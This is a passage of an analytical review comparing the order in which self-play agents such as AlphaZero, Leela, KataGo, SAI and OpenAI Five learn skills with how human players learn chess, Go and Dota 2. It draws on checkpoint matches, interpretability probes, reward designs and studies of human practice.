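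Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving an early checkpoint many more simulations. Its positional play should improve greatly if shallow search is limiting it, but much less if the value output does not yet evaluate positions well.

McGrath and colleagues looked for evidence in matches between checkpoints. Kramnik chose ten tactical openings, including lines from the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian defence, and ten positional ones, including the Berlin defence and the Queen's Gambit Declined. All twenty are equal for White and Black according to opening theory. Each pair of checkpoints played 100 games from each opening at about one second per move, with each checkpoint playing both colours. The table gives the results for the later checkpoint.

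| Training steps | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later checkpoint's advantage was larger in tactical openings, by 22 points in the earlier comparison and 29 points in the later one. McGrath and colleagues call the difference "circumstantial evidence" that the agent may learn tactics earlier or faster, but say other explanations are possible.

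If all the games were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 36 points either way for the earlier difference of 22, and about 23 points for the later difference of 29. The earlier difference could then easily be chance, and the later one would be only slightly too large to be explained by chance. But the games were not independent, because each set had only ten openings and the same two networks played each opening 100 times, so a few unusual openings could produce either difference.

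Draws are a bigger problem because the Elo calculation counts a draw as half a win. An opening that often leads to draws therefore makes any two players look closer in strength. In the later comparison, 58.4% of the positional games were drawn. Even if the 128,000-step version had won all the rest, its advantage would have been only 154 points, about the same as the 152 points it led by in tactical openings.

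Leaving out the draws reverses the result. In the earlier comparison, the later checkpoint won 95% of the remaining games in tactical openings and 98% in positional ones. In the later comparison, it won 81% and 91%. This calculation isn't fair either, since a stronger player should turn some draws into wins. The direction of the difference depends on how one counts draws, so one can't tell from the matches which kind of skill improved more.

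The matches also measure how much the agent improved, not the order in which it learned. If tactics come first, the agent should gain more in tactical openings early on and more in positional openings later, as its positional play catches up. These matches cover only two periods, and the agent gained more in tactical openings in both. They leave out the first 32,000 steps, when the agent learned about material, and everything after 128,000, when positional play had the most time to catch up. The openings also don't fully separate the two skills, because a player can still lose a piece in a game that begins quietly.

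The remaining evidence, Kramnik's impression of the sample games and the argument about search depth, makes it plausible that the agent with search plays good tactics before good positional chess. Neither is much evidence about the raw network, which might learn the two in a different order.

### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that copies the search's choices might learn only which moves tend to be good, or it might learn to look ahead itself. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on a Leela network without search. The network had learned from data that earlier networks produced using search. It is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information.

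Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They then made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that greatly lowered the network's confidence in the right move but hardly affected the weaker version. Next they ran the network on the original position and replaced its activations for one square with those from the changed position. If the network's confidence in the right move fell, the original activations for that square had held information the network needed.

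The square where the player's next piece would land, two plies after the first move, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most important unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the move two plies ahead from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

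They replaced activations and measured the effect on the output, so their evidence is causal, whereas probes alone can find only correlations. But they chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also examined only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can represent two alternative lines at once. When he disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other. He also detected the player's moves four and six plies after the first, but the signal at six plies was weak, and all the results varied greatly with the type of position.

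The network's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes 8,648 puzzles in which the same kind of Leela network had the right move at an intermediate layer and replaced it with a wrong one by the final layer. Almost half of these puzzles end in checkmate. Signs of look-ahead remained, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. They also ran Leela's training search on the same positions, and on average 93.1% of its visits went to the right move.

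In these positions, when a tactic counts as learned depends entirely on how researchers measure it. A probe could find the tactic inside the network, and the agent with search would play it, while the raw network would still get it wrong at the end of training. None of these look-ahead studies tested Leela at different points in training, so nobody knows when the ability appeared. Researchers could repeat them on earlier checkpoints to learn whether the network looks two plies ahead before it looks four plies ahead, and how long after the agent with search it solves the same puzzles.

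### Human calculation

People have no search that works before they know anything about the game. They calculate slowly and follow only a few lines of play. AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than older chess engines but, as McGrath and colleagues note, still many more than a person would. People also have to practise calculating, and players in the four-in-a-row experiments planned more deeply as they gained experience.

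A person who can examine only a few moves has to know which ones are worth examining. Chess lessons on forks, pins and discovered attacks help because pupils learn from each pattern where to look. A pupil who knows about queen forks but not discovered attacks will check for forks and overlook a discovered attack, even if both win a piece in three plies.

These tactics are much the same for a tree search because each is a short sequence that wins a piece. Once the value output reflects material, an agent with search should begin to use all three at about the same time. A tactic's length in plies and the number of plausible replies should matter more than its type. Ladders fit this account because people understand them easily, but they can run too long for the search to finish. The raw network should learn these patterns in a third order, which depends on how often each one occurs in its games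 and how easily the network can compute it.

These three tactics, which form free pairs, are therefore useful for comparing agents with people. Researchers could collect equally long puzzles of each type and test every checkpoint with and without search. If the agent starts solving all three types together when tested with search, but one after another without it, researchers should compare the raw network's order with that of human learners. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the network learns from a search that could already play all three tactics, while a pupil practises against opponents who also miss them.

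Tactics come before positional play in both the chess syllabus and Kramnik's account of AlphaZero, but probably for partly different reasons. The syllabus reflects trainers' judgement of what beginners need, whereas AlphaZero's search can find many tactics as soon as its network can roughly estimate what the pieces are worth.

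## What changes when winning is the only goal?

An AlphaZero-type agent has to learn what the pieces are worth from game results alone, and a narrow win earns the same +1 as a crushing one. Human teachers give pupils intermediate goals, such as winning pieces in chess or taking territory in Go, long before the pupils can see how those goals lead to a win. Even strong Go players tend to estimate the value of a move in points, according to *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020).

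### How an agent comes to value material

Training pushes the value output towards the average result. In a game without draws, this average is 2P − 1, where P is the probability of winning. Any feature of the position that changes P can therefore affect the value, even though the agent receives no reward for that feature.

How soon a network learns a feature depends partly on how well the feature predicts the result. As an invented example, suppose that among weak players, a side with an extra queen wins 80% of games and a side with slightly more space wins 51%. A network that values every position at 0 has an average squared error of 1. Learning about the queen raises the value of those positions to 0.6 and cuts the error to 0.64. Learning about space raises the value to 0.02 and cuts the error only to 0.9996, so learning about the queen reduces the error 900 times as much.

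Once both players stop losing queens, small advantages are more likely to decide the game. If the side with more space now wins 55% of the time, learning about space reduces the error 25 times as much as before. Sub-goals that only weakly predict the result when players are poor should therefore emerge late. Material did come before space in AlphaZero's value output, but material is also easier to compute, which may explain the order.

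### A safe half point or a likely 20 points

A sub-goal that usually helps a player win can conflict with winning. Suppose a Go player can choose between a cautious move that wins by half a point with probability 0.99 and an ambitious move that wins by 20 points with probability 0.95. If either move fails, the player loses by 20 points.

| | Cautious move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning | 0.99 | 0.95 |
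| Average result, counting +1 or −1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Average result in points | 0.3 | 18 |

An agent rewarded only for winning chooses the cautious move, while a learner who maximises points chooses the ambitious one. The cautious move would have the better average in points only if losing meant losing by more than about 463 points. That is impossible, because the board has only 361 points and komi, the bonus White receives for moving second, typically adds just 7.5.

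*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) warns that training an AlphaGo-type program on points would weaken it. The program's search averages the values of many positions, so a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

The win-only agent doesn't weigh points against safety. Irpan (2016) makes this correction to a similar example, in which AlphaGo chooses a 90% chance of winning by one point over an 80% chance of winning by ten. AlphaGo has no information about the margin, so it would still choose the 90% option if the margins were swapped.

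### Slack moves in won games

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained afterwards that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and takes the path it rates as most certain, according to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017).

Some of the points that such programs give away buy no safety, however. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why with a formula for the probability of winning:

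P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

Here d is the expected lead in points, including komi, and β is larger when the lead is more certain. With β = 1, wasting two points cuts a player's chance of winning from 73% to 27% if the player leads by one point, but only from 99.995% to 99.97% if the player leads by ten. Errors in the network's value estimates can easily be larger than that second difference, so the search may not favor the better move.

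Chess and shogi programs have the same problem with game length instead of points. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) points out that they have no incentive to win in fewer moves and often play clearly inferior moves once victory is assured.

Morandin and colleagues built SAI, a Go program whose networks estimate d and β. During play, SAI can evaluate positions as if its opponent had received extra points, which makes a won game look closer than it is. The researchers tested three strong networks on a 9-by-9 board, each playing White against a much weaker network.

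| Aim during play | Games won | Average margin in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| Win, with some attention to the margin | 96.5% | 16.6 points |
| Gain every possible point | 80.8% | 31.2 points |

The networks were the same in every row, so they already had the ability to win by more when they aimed only to win. Giving moderate weight to the margin more than doubled it, and the networks won almost as many games. When they pursued every point, they lost about one in six of the games they would otherwise have won.

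The researchers also asked two strong amateurs to look for inferior moves by the winner in 40 games against that weak network, without telling them which program had won. The amateurs found none in 18 of the 20 games played by SAI, which gave some weight to the margin, and none in 11 of Leela Zero's 20. These were different programs, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. But SAI also played inferior moves against people when the researchers set it to aim only at winning.

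Slack moves make it harder to tell when an agent learned a skill. An agent that wastes points in won endgames might seem not to have learned to play endgames accurately, when it has only stopped distinguishing between winning moves. Test positions should therefore be so close that losing a single point changes the winner, like the forced positions used in Hex.

AlphaGo also sometimes loses points when it doesn't have a safe lead. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan Hui describes a game in which White gave up territory at move 126, which he calls a mistake. A few moves later, Black's chance of winning stood at 53%. In *Challenge Match* (Fan, 2016), he describes AlphaGo letting a group die in the middle of its fifth game against Lee Sedol. The loss looked like a blunder, but AlphaGo's estimate of its chances barely changed, and it soon gained a large area elsewhere.

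Maximizing the probability of winning causes more trouble when the agent is losing. In the fourth game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo fell behind and began to make threats that its opponent could easily refute. Kierulf notes in *Wishful Thinking* that these moves lost points or future opportunities. If every move seems almost certain to lose, the probability of winning barely helps the agent choose between them. A person who counts points can still try to reduce the deficit and wait for a mistake.

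### Training on points instead

Rewarding points throughout training may be one way to give an agent a more human goal. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Leela Zero that learned to predict the final score difference on a 9-by-9 board instead of the winner, and whose search chose moves by expected score. After 1.4 million self-play games, its best network was about 1,500 Elo points weaker than SAI, which had learned from wins and losses. By the usual formula, it would win about one in 5,600 games against SAI.

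The score may be a poor target because it hardly distinguishes a narrow win from a narrow loss. The researchers divided the score by 81, the number of points on the board, so winning by half a point counted as +0.006 and losing by half a point as −0.006. With a win-or-loss target, these games count as +1 and −1. A network trained on the score can therefore predict it with only a small error and still be wrong about who won.

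One of the researchers, a strong amateur, beat the program in 14 of 15 games. The program attacked directly and seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better result. In balanced positions, it sometimes played so aggressively to increase its lead that it lost. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's early focus on capturing stones. A points objective might prolong that stage, but the researcher played only against the best network, so those games can't show when it learned anything. Pasqualini and colleagues measured overall strength during training, not individual skills.

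SAI and Leela Zero differ in their inputs as well as their objectives. Morandin and colleagues gave SAI's network information about liberties and illegal moves that Leela Zero's network doesn't receive, and this may account for some of the gap.

### KataGo's extra targets

KataGo's network also learns about points, but without replacing the win-or-loss target. Wu trained it to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board at the end of the game. For ownership, he added this term to the loss:

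−w Σ o log ô

The sum covers every point and both players. For each player, o is 1 if that player owns the point at the end of the game, 0.5 if the players share it and 0 if the opponent owns it. The network's prediction of o is ô, and w is the term's weight.

Suppose the network gives Black a 90% chance of owning each point in a 20-point area, but White captures the stones there and takes it. Each of those points then adds 2.30 to the loss before weighting, compared with 0.11 if the prediction had been right. The correction is therefore concentrated on that area. If the only training signal were that Black had lost, the network would need many games to learn which part of the board was responsible.

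Wu added two terms for the score. One rewards the network for giving a high probability to the exact final score, and the other penalises it more the further its prediction is from that score.

Wu measured how much each of his improvements helped by running ablations, training runs of about two days that each left out one component. The table compares the runs after the same amount of self-play computation.

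| Component removed | Elo | Training needed to reach the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame adjustments | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Random variation in the amount of search | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Forced exploration of some moves | 1,276 | 1.25 |

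Removing the ownership and score targets slowed learning the most. The full version of KataGo would win about 75% of games against the version without them. The targets still helped at the end of these runs, when KataGo had reached about professional strength, so they did more than teach the basics. This is good evidence that intermediate results are a useful learning signal, at least in Go, where the final score and the ownership of points determine the winner.

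Wu's ablations used match results to measure how strong the networks became and how quickly, but did not record when they learned particular skills. The run without the extra targets may have learned everything in the same order but more slowly, or it may have fallen behind mainly in life-and-death and territory, which the ownership target trains most directly. Probing both runs for those concepts at matching checkpoints would distinguish between these possibilities.

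Predicting the score is also different from being rewarded for it. OpenAI gave its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, a shaped reward, which includes rewards for intermediate achievements, whereas KataGo's ownership target only gives the network something more to predict. But KataGo's search does add a bonus for points. For a final lead of x points, it maximises the average of

u = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

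where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the score the network expects before the move. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and to 0.4 afterwards. The arctangent flattens out, so each extra point counts for less as the lead grows.

With c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, the cautious move in the earlier example is worth about 0.99 and the ambitious move about 1.13. KataGo would choose the ambitious move, so it is not a win-only agent. The bonus depends on the network's score prediction, so removing the score targets probably disabled the bonus too, although Wu doesn't say so. If so, the ablation changed the agent's goal as well as removing a learning signal.

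### Sub-goals as a summary of wins and losses

People also learn from wins and losses, and a teacher's advice may summarise what earlier players learned that way. On this view, a Go teacher recommends taking territory because players who took more of it won. AlphaZero's value output also summarises wins and losses, but the agent has to produce that summary itself instead of receiving it from a teacher.

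In the 2016 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Go players debated whether maximising the lead in territory also maximises the chance of winning. Bill Spight argued that it generally does. Another player objected that greed may be punished, and Spight replied that a player whose greed is punished has not maximised the lead. That answers the objection for a player who can foresee every reply, but the cautious and ambitious moves show that it fails when the outcome is uncertain. Mike Novack made the more practical point that people can't calculate their probability of winning, and that the move with the highest probability is usually the one that maximises the lead anyway.

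People can also keep following a rule of thumb after it stops being useful. According to a Go saying, stones on the second line from the edge bring only defeat. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones there for just four points of territory. The stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo went on to secure a winning advantage. DeepMind says most players would have rejected the sequence at once, though the saying is presumably sound advice for beginners.

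Strong players learn when not to follow such advice. Wu observes that in many strategy games, strong players choose simple options when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing, as if they cared more about the result than the margin. A pupil may therefore learn to count points first and to give them up for safety later. A win-only agent could learn these in the opposite order, because it has reason to prefer safety as soon as it can judge its chances, but exact counting helps it only in close games.

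Researchers could test this without changing the reward. A post on the blog of Jane Street, Wu's employer, describes a project to train KataGo on a famous Go problem from 1713. The developers repeatedly reset komi to KataGo's current estimate of the fair value, so each game started out roughly even and a single point could decide it. An agent trained this way from the start should learn to count earlier than one trained with a fixed komi, even though both would learn only from wins and losses.

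## What changes when there is no teacher and every opponent is equally weak?

Resetting komi makes accurate counting matter by changing the games an agent learns from, but the opponent affects those games even more. A beginner at a chess club may lose a queen to a fork in the first game and then have the opponent explain how it happened. In a self-play agent's first games, neither side sets up forks on purpose, both sides miss most of the other's mistakes, and nobody explains anything.

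### Mistakes that cost nothing

A mistake affects the result only if the opponent takes advantage of it. Let q be the probability that the opponent does so, and D the amount by which this lowers the player's chance of winning. The mistake then costs qD on average. In otherwise even games, that cost stands out from chance (by two standard errors) after about

n = 1/(qD)²

games that contain the mistake. The table gives n for an invented chess mistake with D = 0.3, when the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn.

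| Opponent | Punishment takes one move | Punishment takes three moves |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 10,000 games | 8.1 billion games |
| Finds each right move half the time | 44 games | 711 games |
| Finds each right move nine times in ten | 14 games | 21 games |

AlphaGo Zero played only 4.9 million games in its three-day run. A real agent needs far fewer games than the first row suggests because its network can apply what it learns in one position to similar ones, and its search finds some short punishments. Still, an agent should learn from game results about mistakes with short punishments first, and about other mistakes only once its copies can carry out the longer punishments. A human beginner who plays a strong club member starts in the bottom row.

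Weak players also seldom reach the positions where refined skills matter. Counting a close endgame helps only if both players have kept the game close. Even a Go group with two eyes is safe only if its owner doesn't fill them. Silver and colleagues let AlphaGo Zero fill its own eyes, which earlier programs ruled out. Its first games were almost random, so it must often have exposed its own living groups to capture, and making two eyes would have done little to help it win.

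### Self-play as a curriculum

Equal opponents also have advantages, because the opponent improves along with the agent and the games get harder at roughly the rate the agent can handle. Self-play can therefore work as a curriculum, an ordered selection of material to learn from, without anyone designing it. Plaat writes that self-play methods "teach themselves which examples to learn from". For example, AlphaGo Zero's network always trained on only the latest 500,000 games, about a tenth of the run's total, so the nearly random early games soon dropped out of the data.

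Results are also most informative when the players are equal. If each side wins half the games, each result carries 1 bit of information, by the same entropy formula used for chess openings. If a beginner loses to a master 99% of the time, each result carries only 0.08 bits. The beginner can still learn a lot from the master's replies, which show what was wrong with the previous move.

However, this curriculum adjusts only the strength of the opposition, not the topics. A Go book can print twenty ladders in a row, whereas two copies of an agent meet ladders only when their own moves produce them. The copies also have the same blind spots. If the network gives a strong move almost no probability, neither side is likely to play it, so the games are unlikely to contain evidence that it is strong. AlphaGo Zero adds noise to its search, which makes such moves possible but still uncommon.

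AlphaGo Zero's data also contained few positions from the ends of one-sided games. To save computation, it resigned when it was clearly losing, except in a tenth of games, which it played to the end. Chess teachers, by contrast, often use such positions. For example, the Steps Method has a lesson on checkmate with a rook, which starts from positions that are already won.

### What people use instead

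People learn from stronger opponents, explanations, problem collections and records of other people's games. In *The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise*, Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues (2005) asked two large samples of tournament players how much time they had spent on various chess activities. Serious solitary study was the strongest predictor of skill. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours on it in their first decade of serious play, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

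Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalysed the raw data from 377 of these players. The table shows how closely each of the five kinds of experience, measured on a logarithmic scale, was related to a player's highest rating.

| Experience | Correlation with highest rating |
|---|---|
| Hours of serious study | 0.58 |
| Chess books owned | 0.58 |
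| Hours of tournament play | 0.43 |
| Years of private lessons | 0.38 |
| Years of group lessons | 0.30 |

On its own, tournament play would account for about 18% of the variation in ratings (0.43 squared). But players who studied more also tended to play more tournaments. After Burgoyne and colleagues controlled for study and lessons, tournament play explained only another 0.6% of the variation.

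They also tested whether study helps more when a teacher guides it, and found no sign that it does. But even people who study alone usually get help from other players, because they learn from books of games, problems and explanations that those players put together. The figures depend on people's memories of how they spent their time, and strong players may study more and buy more books because they are already good at chess.

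*Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) used time-stamped records of 44,213 Chess.com players instead of relying on memory. The players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, but activities closer to deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient at raising their ratings.

A self-play agent spends all its time on games, but AlphaGo Zero's games share one feature with study, the more efficient method: the search gives the network a suggested correction for each position. However, that correction can be wrong in exactly the positions the network misunderstands.

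### Human games in place of self-play

Silver and colleagues came close to changing only an agent's training data. They trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design on amateur games from the Go server KGS, then compared it with the self-play network after each had trained for three days.

| Test on professional games | Human games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
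| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better than the self-play agent at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting who would win. (The paper's main text says it was better at both, but the paper's table of errors shows otherwise.) It also played better at first, but the self-play agent overtook it within 24 hours and became much stronger. Even the larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days, predicted only 51.3% of professional moves.

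A network can therefore learn sensible moves from human games long before it could discover them through self-play. This helps explain how a person who has read a few books can play a respectable opening but still make elementary mistakes. But the two networks were also trained differently. The human-trained one learned to copy the single move a person had played, whereas the self-play one learned from the search's probabilities for all the moves. To prevent overfitting, Silver and colleagues also gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the weight in the human-trained network's loss, which may be why that network predicted winners less well.

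AlphaGo Master learned from human games before it began self-play, which makes it closer to a human player who studies first and then plays. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, which beat it by 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed inputs and a different way of evaluating positions, so the result doesn't prove that the human games held it back.

Silver and colleagues didn't test any of these networks for particular skills during training, so we can't infer much about learning order from the comparisons. But another of their experiments could be extended to study it. To compare network designs, they trained several networks on the final 2 million games of an earlier self-play run, which contain no human moves and no weak play. Researchers could save checkpoints of such a network during training and test them on captures, ladders and life-and-death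 to see which parts of AlphaGo Zero's order remain without weak opponents.

### One Go problem

KataGo's developers changed the data differently, by starting self-play games from positions in problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider this the hardest Go problem ever composed. According to the post on Jane Street's blog, Go programs, including KataGo after a 19-day training run, had almost completely failed at it. The problem contains very unusual shapes and long fights between large groups in which one liberty can decide the outcome.

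The developers trained KataGo for another week. About 70% of its games now used positions from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that kept its general play from getting worse. About a sixth of the problem games began at the problem's initial position. The others began at random points in variations that people had analysed or that KataGo preferred. KataGo received only the positions, without any human opinion about the best move.

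By the end of the week, KataGo had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found, and it seemed to have found some mistakes in their analysis. In the best human solution, Black wins by three points, but KataGo found new moves that seemed to let White win by one or two. During training it switched repeatedly between known human variations. It found the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the human solution, only in the last few days.

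The network and the learning method hardly changed, so KataGo's earlier failure must have come largely from its data. It learned these tactics in one week of training on relevant positions, after failing to learn them in nineteen days of ordinary games. The positions an agent's games start from can therefore affect when it learns a skill, even if nobody shows it the answer.

However, this was a single informal run with no comparison group, so the developers don't know how well KataGo would have done without the human variations as starting points. The network was also already very strong when the run began, so it's unclear whether a beginner network would benefit in the same way. An agent that still plays almost at random would probably learn little from most positions in a problem this hard.

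### People learning unfamiliar games

Chess players who have never had any instruction are hard to find, but researchers can teach people the rules of an unfamiliar game and let them play without further instruction. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, recorded 709 games by 32 graduate students who had not recently played the game they were given. Each student played at least 11 full games.

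The study uses three games in which an obvious move is often a bad one. In its version of Four in a Row, pieces drop down columns, unlike in van Opheusden and colleagues' experiments. Othello6 is Othello on a 6-by-6 board, where players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In CircleCat, the player places walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge.

| Game | Obvious move | Sign of better play | Players who improved |
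|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Extend or block the most visible line | Chooses the objectively best column more often | 12 of 12 |
| Othello6 | Flip as many discs as possible | Finds the best move more often when it matters most | 10 of 11 |
| Othello6 | Flip as many discs as possible | Keeps more moves available than the opponent | 7 of 11 |
| CircleCat | Block the cell nearest the cat | Cuts off more of the cat's exits | 9 of 9 |

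If practice made no difference and each player were equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of at least 10 of 11 improving would be less than 1%, and the chance of at least 7 of 11 improving would be about 27%. The 7-of-11 result is therefore weak evidence, but the others are good evidence that people can move from immediate gains to longer-term ones within a few games and without a teacher.

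AlphaGo Zero made a similar change when it went from capturing greedily to playing for territory and influence. So lessons that start with capture may not be the reason human Go beginners are greedy for captures. But Guo and colleagues selected games with a tempting greedy move and measured how often players avoided it, so they were unlikely to notice any other order of learning. Their participants were also adults who had presumably played other board games.

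Guo and colleagues gave the same games to four agents built on large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text. The agents sometimes improved, but the gains were irregular and often disappeared. These agents do not learn by self-play. Their networks don't train on the games, and they carry over what they have learned as written notes or records of earlier attempts. Their training text may also have included advice about Othello. The researchers deliberately left out agents trained on the games, so their comparison can't show how the order in which a self-play agent learns differs from a person's.

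Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, reduced the role of earlier knowledge by inventing 20 text games with hidden and sometimes absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. The best student in each game had a peak score of 84.3 on average, compared with 81.8 for the best language-model agent. But Li and colleagues picked the best students after seeing their scores, while each agent's score is an average over repeated trials, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical student learns better than the agents.

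The three best students in each game also varied their play more than the agents did. After a worse attempt, they set a new personal best on their next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. A person without a teacher can decide that an approach has failed and try something quite different, while AlphaGo Zero has no such step and relies on randomness for variety.

Explanations based on too little experience can be wrong. After one failed attempt to combine ingredients into a gem, one of the language-model agents wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. A good teacher's rules are valuable largely because they are based on far more games than one beginner has played.

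### What a problem collection could test

People may learn some things earlier than self-play agents because they learn from different data. The clearest example is the conventional values of chess pieces, which teachers tell their students. People also see ladders and odd shapes in Go problem books that rarely come up in self-play. The difference in data is less likely to explain greedy early play, since people and agents both seem to start that way without lessons.

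Difficulty with ladders is harder to attribute to one cause. Ju and colleagues' conventional network was still poor at recognising them after training on strong amateurs' games, so replacing self-play with human games isn't enough to fix the problem. Those games may contain too few ladders, or the network may be slow to learn them however many it trains on. Giving a self-play agent a collection of problems designed for people could help distinguish between these explanations.

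The agent would have to start from random parameters, unlike KataGo, and the collection would have to suit beginners. Researchers would need at least four versions of the training run:

| Where some of the games start | Does the agent receive solutions? | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| The empty board | No | The ordinary self-play order |
| Positions from the agent's own games | No | The effect of varied starting positions alone |
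| Problems from the collection | No | The effect of relevant positions |
| Problems from the collection | Yes, as moves for the policy to copy | The effect of being shown the answer |

Researchers would then test every checkpoint on new positions for each skill, with and without search. The ladder tests should use directions and distances that the collection doesn't cover, because a network could memorise the printed problems. The tests should also include skills that the collection leaves out, such as opening strategy, because time spent on the problems might delay those skills.

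Measuring the agent's overall strength, or when it learns a single skill, wouldn't be enough to show whether the order changed. Suppose that ordinary self-play reaches a set standard in openings after 100,000 training steps and in ladders after 200,000. If the collection cuts these to 50,000 and 100,000, the agent learns twice as fast but in the same order. If it cuts them to 90,000 and 60,000, ladders come first, as they do for people. If ladders still come second even when they appear in a large share of the games, the network's design or the limits of its search would be a better explanation than the data.

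A collection's author also chooses the order of the problems, so some runs should keep the printed order and others should shuffle it. If the agent learns ladders before life-and-death only when it sees the problems in the printed order, it is following the author's order, and its match with human learners is weak evidence about Go. Each version would also need several runs. In some of them, researchers should remove the problems partway through and keep testing, to see whether the agent forgets what it learned from them.

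## How did OpenAI Five's progress compare with that of human Dota 2 players?

The developers of the video game Dota 2 update its rules every few weeks, whereas the rules of chess and Go have stayed nearly the same for centuries. In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, walk along the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. Heroes kill creeps and enemy heroes to earn gold and experience, which they use to become stronger. Towers guard the lanes, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base, usually after about 45 minutes. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team. They constantly choose between collecting gold (farming), fighting the other team and attacking towers.

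### The agent and its reward

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a self-play agent for Dota 2, for 180 days between June 2018 and April 2019. In that time it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game, according to OpenAI (2019). Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that five copies of one network each controlled a hero and chose an action 7.5 times a second, without tree search. The agent played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat them.

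The researchers used their knowledge of the game to design a shaped reward for the agent. Winning earned each hero 5 units. A hero also earned 0.006 for each piece of gold and 0.002 for each point of experience, and lost 1 for dying. At the start of a game, collecting about 830 gold was therefore worth as much as winning. Every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% for each ten minutes of play, because heroes collect far more later in the game. The researchers then subtracted the opposing team's average reward, so a team gained nothing from collecting gold and experience if its opponents did so equally well.

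Another part of the reward controlled teamwork. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

where τ is a setting called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 10 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 and each teammate 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units. Scripts bought its items, chose the order in which heroes improved their abilities, and controlled the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. The agent never learned these parts of the game, so its learning order doesn't include them.

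### The reported stages

The table combines a June 2018 OpenAI post on the agent's early progress with Berner and colleagues' account of its later progress.

| When | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|
| First games | Heroes walk around aimlessly |
| After several hours | Heroes take up positions in the lanes, farm and fight over the middle lane |
| After several days | Heroes try to steal bonus gold from their opponents' side and move between lanes to gain an advantage |
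| Later, by 6 June 2018 | All five heroes attack together |
| Early in the main run | The team puts large fights ahead of gathering resources |
| Later in the main run | The team gives more resources to its strongest heroes, and avoids fights and farms when behind |

The first four rows describe a version from before the main run, which started on 30 June according to Berner and colleagues. (An OpenAI post from August says the agent's parameters had been training since 9 June.) The table therefore combines two training runs, and a skill that came late in the first may have come early in the second. The times also look closer to human learning times than they are. The agent played 180 years of games a day, so "several hours" means decades of play, while a person can learn to stay in a lane within a few games.

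Berner and colleagues do not say when the last two stages occurred. They write that the early agent either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Their list of matches against people gives a rough idea of when this changed.

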